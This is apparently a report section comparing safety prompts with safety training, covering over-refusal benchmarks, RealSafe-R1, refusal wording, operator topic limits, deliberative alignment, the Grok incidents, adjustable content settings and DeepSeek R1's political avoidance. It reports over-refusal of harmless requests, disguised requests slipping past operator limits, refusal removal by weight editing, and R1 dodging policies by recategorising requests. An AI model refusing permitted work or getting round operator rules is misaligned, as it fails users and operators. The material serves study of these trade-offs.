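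*Teaching AI to Embody Characters* describes a variant that trained Llama 3.1 8B on five new characters in 47 runs. The share of hostile prompts that broke the character fell from 65% to 35%, and reasoning quality dropped slightly. Without a system prompt, the share of replies in character rose from 64% to 84%. The 64% is surprisingly high for a model with no character training, so the scoring was probably lenient.

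Another limitation is that Maiya and colleagues tested only models with four to eight billion weights. *A list of research directions in character training* also questions the use of DPO, which it says does not generalise well to models that reason before answering. It proposes having the student model write the responses during distillation, as in the newer form of context distillation.

### Anthropic's character training

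Anthropic used character training in a commercial product before any open version existed. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), Claude 3 was the first model to receive it. Researchers wrote a list of traits, and Claude generated messages relevant to each one, such as questions about values. Claude was then shown the traits, wrote several responses to each message, and ranked the responses by how well they fitted the traits. Researchers trained a preference model on those rankings and used it to train Claude to have the traits. No people rated the responses, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour.

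Unlike in the open method, Claude ranked its own responses instead of imitating a separate teacher. Anthropic hoped that a richer character would make Claude more discerning about which potentially harmful tasks to avoid, and one trait encouraged Claude to disagree openly with views it considered unethical, extreme or factually mistaken. The clearest change concerned questions about AI sentience. Anthropic had previously trained models to deny being sentient or to avoid the subject, but the character training for Claude 3 treated it as an uncertain question that the model could explore. The post reports no refusal rates and does not compare the training with a prompt, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic intended than of what the training achieved.

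Anthropic's later research looks at what a model should learn before or alongside examples of good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow. Two models with identical later fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on those documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining the reasons behind rules can help good behaviour carry over to new situations. Khursheed and colleagues saw little such benefit in gpt-oss-20b, where constitutions with and without reasons gave similar results before and after the contrary training.

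## Safety instructions compared with safety training

A developer who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests can put safety rules in the system prompt or train the model on examples of refusals. Either method can also make the model refuse harmless requests, so a useful comparison must measure both effects. Published results differ on which method does better, and much of the difference comes from how each developer wrote the prompt or chose the training data.

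### The Harvard experiment

For a Harvard course on AI safety, a student tested whether instructions could make up for missing safety training. Both models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little safety training, while RealSafe-R1-8B was trained further to refuse harmful requests.

The student wrote three system prompts. "Minimal" was four sentences describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that refuses unsafe requests briefly and offers alternatives. "Principles" listed eight general values, including truthfulness and respect for privacy. "Rules" had about thirty lines of specific instructions on subjects ranging from weapons to medical advice. The student ran each model without a prompt and with every combination of one or more of the three, for a total of eight configurations.

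Each run used 150 ordinary harmless requests, 50 hard harmless ones and 200 toxic ones from OR-Bench, the over-refusal test that Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built. The hard set contains harmless requests that several leading models had refused, such as how to write a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter. Each run also used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The student ran everything three times, drawing new samples each time.

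Every prompt greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of toxic requests, and the best ones brought it within 5% of RealSafe's rate. RealSafe also refused 98 to 100% of the hard harmless requests. With the best prompts, the DeepSeek model refused about half as many of those, and a tenth to a fifth as many ordinary harmless requests as RealSafe did.

The DeepSeek model over-refused most with the minimal prompt, so more detailed instructions did not make it more cautious. The minimal prompt was vague, which perhaps left the model to err on the side of refusing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not show this pattern. On the hard set, GPT-4o and Claude over-refused least with the principles, and Gemini over-refused least with the rules.

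The main weakness of the experiment is that the two models started from different bases, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so safety training was not the only difference between them. The student also capped the length of replies, and the DeepSeek model often ran out of tokens before answering an MMLU-Pro question. Its low MMLU-Pro score is therefore weak evidence of how safety training affects ability. If the cap also cut off replies to OR-Bench requests, it may have hidden some refusals. Each request in the hard set counts for two percentage points, results varied a lot between runs, and the student did no significance tests.

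### How RealSafe-R1 learned to refuse

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare safety instructions with safety training on the same base model. They gave DeepSeek-R1 harmful requests with an instruction to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly when it found them. Discarding the replies that did not refuse left 10,000 examples from direct requests and 5,000 from jailbreaks. They fine-tuned smaller R1 models on these examples.

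The table shows the percentage of XSTest requests that each model refused outright, before and after this training.

| Model size | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5 | 85.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 |
| 7 billion | 35.5 | 98.0 | 8.4 | 88.8 |
| 8 billion | 24.5 | 87.0 | 6.8 | 35.6 |
| 14 billion | 24.5 | 87.0 | 4.8 | 23.6 |
| 32 billion | 26.5 | 81.0 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

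The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless requests rose fivefold, though Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight. Training raised the log-odds of refusal by 3.0 for harmful requests and 2.0 for harmless ones, so the model learned to distinguish between them to some extent but also became much more likely to refuse in general. Its average score on mathematics, science, coding and truthfulness tests did not fall.

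The base model clearly affects how often a safety-trained model refuses harmless requests. After training on the same examples, the 7-billion-parameter version, built on a Qwen model, refused 88.8% of them, while the 8-billion-parameter version, built on Llama, refused 35.6%. A gap that large makes it hard to attribute the Harvard result to the choice between prompting and training.

The training data probably explain much of the over-refusal. Every example ended in a refusal, so nothing in the data showed the model when to answer. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, where every example ends in an answer, has the opposite effect and weakens refusals.

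Other safety training for the same family of models led to fewer refusals of harmless requests. *R1-ACT* (2025) trained R1-8B on only 1,000 examples, after which the model complied with 88.0% of harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to an average of 6.9% of harmful ones. The same training did not solve the problem for the smallest R1 model, which complied with just 47.2% of harmless requests.

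### The wording of a refusal

Zhang's team also instructed DeepSeek-R1 to use words such as "sorry" in its refusals. Later work suggests that stock phrases of this kind cause over-refusal themselves. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful requests from a set called MaliciousInstruct and harmless ones from XSTest:

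| Replies to harmful requests in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal followed by reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal alone | 2% | 48% |
| Reasons alone | 6% | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 5% | 80% |

Removing the stock refusal from the training examples nearly doubled the share of harmless requests the model answered, but the model also answered a few more harmful ones. On four test sets that included jailbreaks, the model trained on reasons alone was about as safe as the one trained on refusals with reasons.

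The apology seems to be only part of the problem. When the researchers began every reasons-only reply with "Thank you for asking!", the share of harmless requests answered fell from 71% to 44%. Any fixed opening apparently lets a model associate alarming words with a set response, regardless of what the request means. In another test, the researchers added the stock refusal only to replies to requests containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%, but answered harmless questions about killing or stealing almost as often as before.

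Stock refusals in example exchanges can also make a model refuse harmless requests without any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put a few example exchanges in the prompt of the Llama model before fine-tuning, including two that handled harmful requests. The model answered 81% of harmless XSTest requests when those two examples gave only reasons, and 52% when they began with a stock refusal. Some over-refusal therefore comes from the examples a developer writes, whether the model sees them in a prompt or in training.

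### Prompts that shift over-refusal

Safety prompts tend to increase refusals of harmless requests, but the size of the increase is hard to predict. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that others had designed to reduce over-refusal. On OR-Bench, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 67.17% to 92.95% in Llama-3-8B and from 30.63% to 53.75% in Qwen3-8B. Only Gemma-2-9B improved, with refusals falling from 78.70% to 74.60%. Discussing safety in a prompt may make a model more sensitive to danger even when the prompt is meant to reassure. Xie's team had similarly found that a prompt mentioning only helpfulness made five models answer fewer requests.

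Models that take spoken input respond to prompts in much the same way. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that safety prompts generally made these models refuse more harmless requests, while helpfulness prompts tended to make them refuse fewer, although one model, MiMo-Audio, barely responded to either.

A prompt can also reduce over-refusal by explaining who is asking. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to draft translations and summaries, and its criminal cases contain descriptions of violence and sexual abuse that some models refuse to process. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on extracts from public rulings, deliberately including many that the model had refused or answered with a warning. One sentence identifying the court halved the refusals. A longer prompt that expressly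 permitted sensitive material mainly reduced the warnings and had less effect on refusals.

The researchers also changed the model's weights to suppress refusals. This removed every refusal on the court's tasks but made the model much more willing to help with harmful requests in general. The sentence in the court's prompt, by contrast, affects only conversations that include it.

*Please refuse to answer me!* also used a prompt, but less directly. As a model writes each token, the method compares the model's token probabilities with and without the five-word instruction in the title. The difference estimates how strongly each possible token is associated with refusing. If the model favours the same token with or without the instruction, the request is probably harmful, and the method strengthens the refusal. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference to make an answer more likely. Across three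 models, this cut refusals of harmless requests by about ten percentage points on average and left refusals of malicious ones almost unchanged.

### Training with harmless examples

Training did much better than prompting in an experiment that used both on the same model. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) studied models that can mark a place in an image with a point or a box. A robot or program can act on those coordinates, so a model complies with a harmful request if it marks the right place.

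Without a safety prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of one set of harmful requests when it had to answer in words, but only 9.7% when it had to mark a location. A prompt with instructions to refuse, and harmless placeholder coordinates to give when refusing, raised the refusal rate for location requests to 39.5%. After training, the model refused 96.5% of the location requests without any safety prompt.

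The prompt also caused far more over-refusal than training did. With the prompt, the model refused 43.7% of harmless questions that it had to answer in words, up from none, while the trained model refused 2.0%. Unlike RealSafe's data, the training set included harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, with correct answers from the model itself. Even so, training raised refusals from 15.3% to 24.7% on MOSSBench, a separate over-refusal test.

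The prompt did little to make the model apply its existing caution to a different kind of output. Training did, but only when the training examples also covered that kind of output. When Shayegani and colleagues trained the model only on refusals of requests for written answers, it refused just 1.8% of the harmful location requests, fewer than before training.

### Keeping a model on one subject

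Some limits exist only because an operator has set them. A bank's assistant might have to refuse a physics question that a general chatbot should answer, so general safety training cannot supply the rule. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to create 21 assistants, each confined to a particular job, and tested them with questions about their jobs and with 3,351 off-topic questions from MMLU.

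To see how much detail a prompt needs, the researchers divided each one into eight sections and added them one at a time. The results varied between models:

| Model | Measure | One section | Six sections | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off-topic requests refused | 18.38% | 84.64% | 70.69% |
| | On-topic requests answered | 99.52% | 97.05% | 96.29% |
| Mistral-24B | Off-topic requests refused | 88.90% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
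| | On-topic requests answered | 90.57% | 78.04% | 71.73% |
| Qwen3-30B | Off-topic requests refused | 29.76% | 74.57% | 82.29% |
| | On-topic requests answered | 77.05% | 72.67% | 71.24% |

(The paper's text gives Llama's peak as 74.64%. That is probably a misprint, since its table of results has 80.67% for seven sections.)

The sections had different contents, so length alone may not explain the changes. Most of Llama's improvement came with the fifth section, which raised refusals from 32.55% to 73.45%. Longer prompts had little effect on Llama's answers to legitimate requests, but Mistral answered nearly 19 percentage points fewer, so Lei and colleagues' conclusion that the effect was small does not hold for Mistral. A prompt can therefore produce the same trade-off as safety training, even when the subject matter is harmless.

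The assistants did much worse when off-topic requests were disguised as part of the job. Llama answered at least 95% of these however long the prompt was, and most other open models answered the majority of them. Some larger commercial models refused many more of them. Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, refused 95.24% of disguised requests and still answered nearly every on-topic request.

The simple form of training that Lei's team tried did not fix the problem. The team fine-tuned two models on 2,000 on-topic and off-topic questions for ten invented assistants. Refusals of plainly off-topic requests then fell from 94.22% to 53.58% in Gemma-3-27B and from 59.57% to 2.91% in Qwen3-4B. The team had collected the on-topic answers without a system prompt, which may have taught the models to pay less attention to system prompts.

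### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about how the policy applies, so that it can use the policy later without having it in the prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used this method for its o-series reasoning models.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. It prompts the model with the relevant part of its safety policy, then trains the model to reason and answer the same way without the policy in the prompt. This step, called context distillation, uses only outputs that score well with a second model, which has access to the policy. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that has access to the policy.

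Ordinary refusal training leaves a model to infer the rules from many examples, whereas this method also trains it on reasoning that refers to those rules.

OpenAI reported that o1 was better at refusing jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless XSTest requests than GPT-4o and other leading models. This shows that a model can improve on both measures. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in more than its safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment.

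The method works only if the model applies the policy faithfully when it reasons. RealSafe's developers considered using written policies, but found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes got around them by putting a harmful request in a less restricted category. They instead used requests that clearly deserved refusal, which avoided this problem but gave the model no practice with borderline cases.

Reasoning had mixed effects in OffTopicEval as well. In the five Qwen3 models that can switch reasoning on or off, turning it on reduced refusals of plainly off-topic requests, for example from 96.52% to 37.91% in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the two sizes with separately trained reasoning versions, the reasoning versions refused more than the ordinary ones. Extra reasoning therefore does not reliably make a model follow its instructions, and whether it helps probably depends on training.

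Even after deliberative alignment, a model may apply the rules inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning from seven larger ones. When they sampled eight replies to each harmful request, most of the samples were safe for many requests that had first received an unsafe reply. The unsafe replies were also closer than the safe ones to the original model's behaviour, as measured by internal signals. Choosing the reply least similar to that behaviour reduced successful attacks by 28 to 35% on three tests, but it required eight times as many replies and lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by 8 to 11%.

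### Which failures belong to which method

A prompt fails when other text has more influence on the model. This caused most of Llama's failures to refuse disguised requests, since a short reminder of the system prompt, placed after the user's request, raised its refusal rate from 4.21% to 85.43%. It still answered 98.29% of on-topic requests, so it was able to apply the rule. Answering one disguised request can further weaken the prompt's effect on later requests. After a Llama assistant for human resources had done so, its refusal rate for plainly off-topic requests fell from 99.60% to 52.99%.

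A prompt's effect also depends on how each model interprets it. The reminder that worked so well for Llama reduced the share of on-topic requests that Gemma answered from 73.71% to 37.14%, but an operator can test another wording the same day.

Training fails when a model generalizes wrongly from its examples. RealSafe's over-refusal is the clearest case, and the Harvard student's prompts did little to reduce it. The experiment with image models showed that balanced data can prevent much of this, but a developer who discovers a gap after release has to train the model again.

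Deciding where a boundary should lie is difficult with either method. OR-Bench tested 32 models, all now old, and found that those that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). A single boundary also suits some users better than others, which is one reason some developers train models to follow content settings that an operator can adjust in the prompt.

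## Content settings in deployed products: Grok and models trained to follow settings

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, an edit to its system prompt went badly wrong. Other developers have tried to make such changes more predictable by training models to follow content settings and to prioritize instructions according to who gives them.

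### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt behind Grok's replies on X. Grok then began raising the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI called the edit unauthorised and said, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the edit bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to tighten that process, monitor Grok around the clock and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February.

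The exact wording of the May edit is uncertain because the version in circulation comes from Grok's replies to users. Those replies described instructions to treat the claim as real and to mention it even when a question was unrelated. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that a language model is not a reliable source on its own instructions. The prompt is still a convincing explanation, because one narrow subject began appearing in unrelated conversations just after the edit.

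The causes of the July incident are harder to separate. Over the 4 July holiday weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, PolitiFact). Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update added old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Dataconomy quotes two of them, "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were involved in anti-white activism. eWeek reported that Grok was also accused of insulting Turkey's president, and that a Turkish court restricted access to its content.

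The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old instructions, reworked the surrounding system and published a new prompt. It restored the account on 12 July.

xAI blamed the old instructions, and the one about tone suggests how they could have worked. A bot told to match the tone of a post will answer an extremist post in an extremist tone. Musk's own first explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", fits this. But the "politically incorrect" line had gone in only days earlier, and xAI changed several things at once when it repaired the system, so the recovery doesn't show which change mattered. Outsiders could not run the same posts through the same model with and without each instruction.

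The model's training probably also contributed. Xie's team found that one safety prompt had very different effects in different models, and the July instructions would presumably have had less effect on a model with stronger training against hate speech. Musk made a similar point in a 12 July post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This was a social media remark, not a test, and Musk did not say which version of Grok he had been working on. xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, by then.

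Grok 4 soon showed two problems that came less from its instructions. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the July incident and answered "MechaHitler". In an account that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison (2025)), xAI attributed the first problem to the model's own reasoning and the second to the text it found online. xAI addressed both by editing the prompt. A prompt can therefore suppress behaviour that no prompt introduced, though the tendency presumably remains in the weights and could return if someone removed the new lines.

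### Training a model to rank instructions

A system prompt has authority only because models are trained to follow it. A model trained only to continue text treats the operator's rules and a user's demand to ignore them as two passages in the same document.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different privileges, and the paper proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Developers can do this by training on conversations that contain such conflicts, with replies that follow the higher-ranked instruction. The usual order puts the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool outputs, such as web pages the model has opened.

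The ranking applies only when instructions conflict. If a bank's prompt limits an assistant to banking and a user asks for the answer in French, the model should do both. If the user tells it to forget the bank and write a horror story, the model should follow the bank's instruction. The ranking would not have helped in the Grok incidents, because the harmful instructions came from xAI's system. A model trained to give the system prompt priority would, if anything, have followed them more closely.

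Models also apply the ranking unreliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave too much weight to the user's request and broke the operator's rule. The ranking has only a few levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing methods tie privilege to labels such as "system" and "user", which developers fix during training. A hospital could not use these labels alone to rank its legal department above its marketing department, since both would write in the system prompt.

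### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults

Ranking instructions also lets a developer decide who may change each rule about content. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives every rule one of five levels of authority. Root rules hold in all circumstances. Only OpenAI can change system-level rules, for example for a particular product or age group. Businesses that build on the model can override developer-level defaults. Both they and their users can override user-level defaults by asking explicitly, while a hint is enough to override a guideline.

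These examples come from the version of October 2025:

| Content | Level | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content about protected groups | Root | Nobody |
| Praise or aid for violent extremism | Root | Nobody |
| Erotica and extreme gore | System | OpenAI |
| Gratuitous insults aimed at a person | User | A business or user who asks for them |
| Swearing | Guideline | Anyone, even by implication |

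A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. A model should roast a balding professor who asks for it, but it should not help a pupil taunt a gay classmate.

The rule on sexual content depends on context as well as authority. The model may not write erotica, but it may produce sexual material where a scientific, historical, news or artistic context makes it appropriate. It should explain sexual intercourse plainly when asked. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, the model should say that it can't be explicit and write a non-graphic version. A phrase search might well record that reply as a refusal. A separate root rule lets the model translate or summarise explicit text that the user supplies, as long as it adds no new explicit content. Material that sexualises children is forbidden in every context.

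A publisher of adult fiction cannot override the erotica rule with its own prompt, because the rule is set at the system level. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it was exploring ways to let adults generate such material. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions of the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly added protections for teenagers. They mention no change to the erotica rule.

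Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly separates fixed rules from adjustable behaviours. A short list of hard constraints, including a ban on sexual material involving children, applies regardless of instructions. Businesses can adjust many other behaviours within Anthropic's policies, for instance by allowing depictions of violence in a fiction-writing product, and can decide how far their users may adjust them. The constitution otherwise relies more on explaining its reasons and leaves more to the model's judgement.

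Neither document changes a model's behaviour by itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the specification "an interface, not an implementation" and says it usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the company's current models. Training may lag behind a new rule or teach the model something that isn't in the rule.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's attempt to loosen its rule on erotica shows how large the gap can be between a rule and a model's behavior. In principle, the company could have allowed erotica for adults with a system message. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. When this drew criticism, Altman said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

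OpenAI postponed the feature to early 2026 and then, in March, shelved it indefinitely. Citing the Financial Times, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says engineers struggled to get models to write explicit material reliably after earlier training had taught them to avoid it. When the engineers trained on data that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. This press account relies on unnamed people and gives no figures, so it can't show how common those scenes were. But it fits the experiments on fine-tuning, in which a change aimed at one kind of content often affected others.

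There were other reasons to stop. Staff questioned whether the feature served the company's mission, and investors thought the profit too small for the risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI's advisory board on well-being opposed the plan unanimously, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The system that estimates users' ages also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error rate of that size would have opened the feature to some 12 million of them. (The Next Web gives the error rate as about 10% of all users.)

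OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotica applied. Meanwhile, the company is using age estimation to restrict content rather than unlock it. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes how in August OpenAI began moving every user it identifies as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager loses some features, a much less serious error than showing erotica to a child.

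### CoSAlign

OpenAI's engineers were trying to change how a model handled one category of content that it had learned to avoid. The research method CoSAlign also fine-tunes an existing model, but teaches it to let the prompt set the boundary for each category. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (*Controllable Safety Alignment*, 2024) wanted a single model that could serve, for example, a game studio that allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs, and a publisher in the Arab world that allows no alcohol. Each customer's settings are written in plain language at the start of the system prompt.

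To build the training data, the researchers began with about 40,000 requests, some harmless and some risky, and grouped the risks into eight categories. A setting can permit any combination of the eight, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possibilities, and ten handwritten templates turned these into 2,560 settings. A language model labelled the risks in each request. The researchers then paired each request with four settings, chosen so that some permitted all the risks in the request, some permitted only part of them and some permitted none.

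Next they collected several replies to each pair, from an ordinary model and from a copy with most of its refusals removed. Judge models recorded which risks each reply contained and whether it addressed the request. Every reply received an error score:

E(y) = α · (permitted risks in y) + β · (forbidden risks in y) + γ · (1 if y doesn't address the request, otherwise 0),

where α is small, γ is larger and β is the largest. The preferred reply in a training pair must contain no forbidden risk, and the rejected one must have a higher error.

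Suppose, with invented values, that α is 0.1, γ is 1 and β is 3, and that a user asks for a tavern brawl. If the settings permit violence, a violent scene gets a penalty of 0.1 and a refusal gets a penalty of 1, so training favours the scene. If the settings forbid violence, the scene's penalty rises to 3, so training favours the refusal. The request and the two replies are the same in both cases, so the model can get both right only by using the settings. Because α is still a small penalty, a reply that fulfils the request without any violence beats both, even where violence is allowed, so the model is permitted to write violence but not encouraged to.

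The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 122,000 such pairs, first with SFT on the preferred replies and then with DPO. They kept weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training data to test settings for unfamiliar risks.

A judge gives each reply in the test a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and a score f that is +1 if the reply respects the settings and −1 if it doesn't. The CoSA-Score is the average of h × f over all replies. A refusal has an h of 0, so it adds nothing to the total, whether or not refusing was right. For example, a model that gave five fully helpful replies within the settings, one fully helpful reply that broke them, and four refusals would score (5 − 1)/10, or 0.4.

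These are the results for settings that did not appear in training:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Helpful, within settings | Helpful, in breach | CoSA-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings in the prompt | 14.7% | 2.9% | 0.091 |
| Settings and five example replies in the prompt | 20.2% | 3.0% | 0.141 |
| Refusals removed, settings in the prompt | 10.5% | 31.9% | −0.120 |
| CoSAlign, SFT only | 40.4% | 15.8% | 0.189 |
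| CoSAlign, SFT and DPO | 42.8% | 8.0% | 0.293 |

The trained model scored twice as high as the best prompt. The gap was about the same size on settings of the kind used in training, where the trained model scored 0.408 and the best prompt scored 0.217. Adding more examples to the prompt did not close the gap, since the benefit levelled off at around 15 examples.

The score somewhat overstates the trained model's advantage. The trained model gave more than twice as many helpful answers as the best prompted version, both within the settings and in breach of them. About 16% of its helpful answers broke the rules, compared with 13% for the prompted version. Much of the improvement therefore came from answering more often. A company might reasonably prefer the prompt if one forbidden answer does it more harm than one useful answer does it good.

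Making the model willing to answer would not have been enough to make it follow the settings. The version with its refusals removed broke the settings in 31.9% of its replies, even though they were in its prompt. Removing GPT-4o's refusals barely reduced how well it followed instructions, but it raised the share of replies to the unfamiliar settings that were helpful but forbidden from 1.8% to 28.6%. A model that has lost its general caution does not automatically follow the limits in its prompt, which may be part of the problem OpenAI's engineers had. In CoSAlign, the DPO stage did most to teach the model what the settings allowed, since it halved the breaches left after SFT while slightly increasing the permitted answers.

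Training a model to rank instructions did not produce this skill either. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers believed had received that training, scored 0.281 by itself, 0.251 with the settings in its prompt and 0.222 with five examples added. The training teaches a model whose instruction to follow, but not how to apply a complicated instruction precisely.

GPT-4o helped to write the training replies and also judged the main test, so its biases may have affected the results. Human raters judged a second, smaller test. It had 200 requests for five realistic customers, written with help from professional red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour from models. The CoSAlign model gave helpful, permitted answers to 77% of the requests and helpful but forbidden answers to 8%. The best prompted model's figures were 64.5% and 23.5%, but it was a different version of Llama with less safety training,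 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CoSAlign. When one customer, an Arab publisher, requested a story about someone opening a bar, the CoSAlign model wrote about a heroine who serves juice, coffee and tea. Both models did worst on requests that were only partly allowed, but the test had only 21 of these.

The training had little effect on other abilities. Average scores on four general tests fell by 0.9 points, and refusals on standard safety tests stayed at almost 99%. When the model also checked its replies and replaced any breach with a refusal, breaches of the unfamiliar settings fell from 8% to 4%, but helpful answers within the settings fell from 42.8% to 36.6%.

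A model that follows its settings closely gives a lot of power to whoever writes them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the provider review every customer's settings, accept them only from authorised people and never give end users direct access to the adjustable model. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt in May 2025, but one person with access bypassed it.

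## Political topics: DeepSeek, R1 1776 and Qwen

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 for anyone to download. R1 avoids subjects that are sensitive to the Chinese government, both on DeepSeek's website and when run on a private computer. The behaviour is therefore in the weights, and an operator who wants different answers has to override the training with a prompt or retrain the model. Researchers and companies have tried both on Chinese models. In one case, retraining removed the refusals, but they came back when the operator compressed the model.

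### How R1 avoids a question

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that, on many political questions, R1 skips its usual written reasoning and either refuses in a sentence or two or gives a stock answer favourable to China. When asked for the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times and predicted complete reunification.

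The team collected questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They wanted questions that R1 avoids only for political reasons, so they discarded any that at least one of three other models treated as unsafe. This step mattered because OpenAI's o3-mini-high avoided about 83% of the questions in an older collection on the same subjects. They then kept the questions that R1 avoided, about 10,030 in English. Stock answers made up 97.3% of R1's replies to these and open refusals 2.7%, so counting only open refusals would have missed nearly all of the avoidance.

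Because a collection chosen in this way can't show how often R1 avoids a subject, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions in each of 96 categories. R1 avoided every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine.

The team also translated the 10,030 questions, which it had selected because R1 avoided all of them in English. R1 avoided 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The differences between the three translations suggest that DeepSeek's training covered some languages more thoroughly than others.

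### What passes to distilled models

DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1, which it made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. These models avoided only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. Most of the questions they avoided were about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

However, distillation can transfer this avoidance of political questions. Naseh's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples and added some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers in the data, the model avoided 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it avoided 82%, and when all ten gave the same short refusal, it avoided 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn. DeepSeek's distilled models probably answer freely because their training data contained very few political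 questions.

The added answers barely affected the model's scores in mathematics and science. But the model began avoiding sensitive questions unrelated to Taiwan, and it skipped its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics.

### R1 1776

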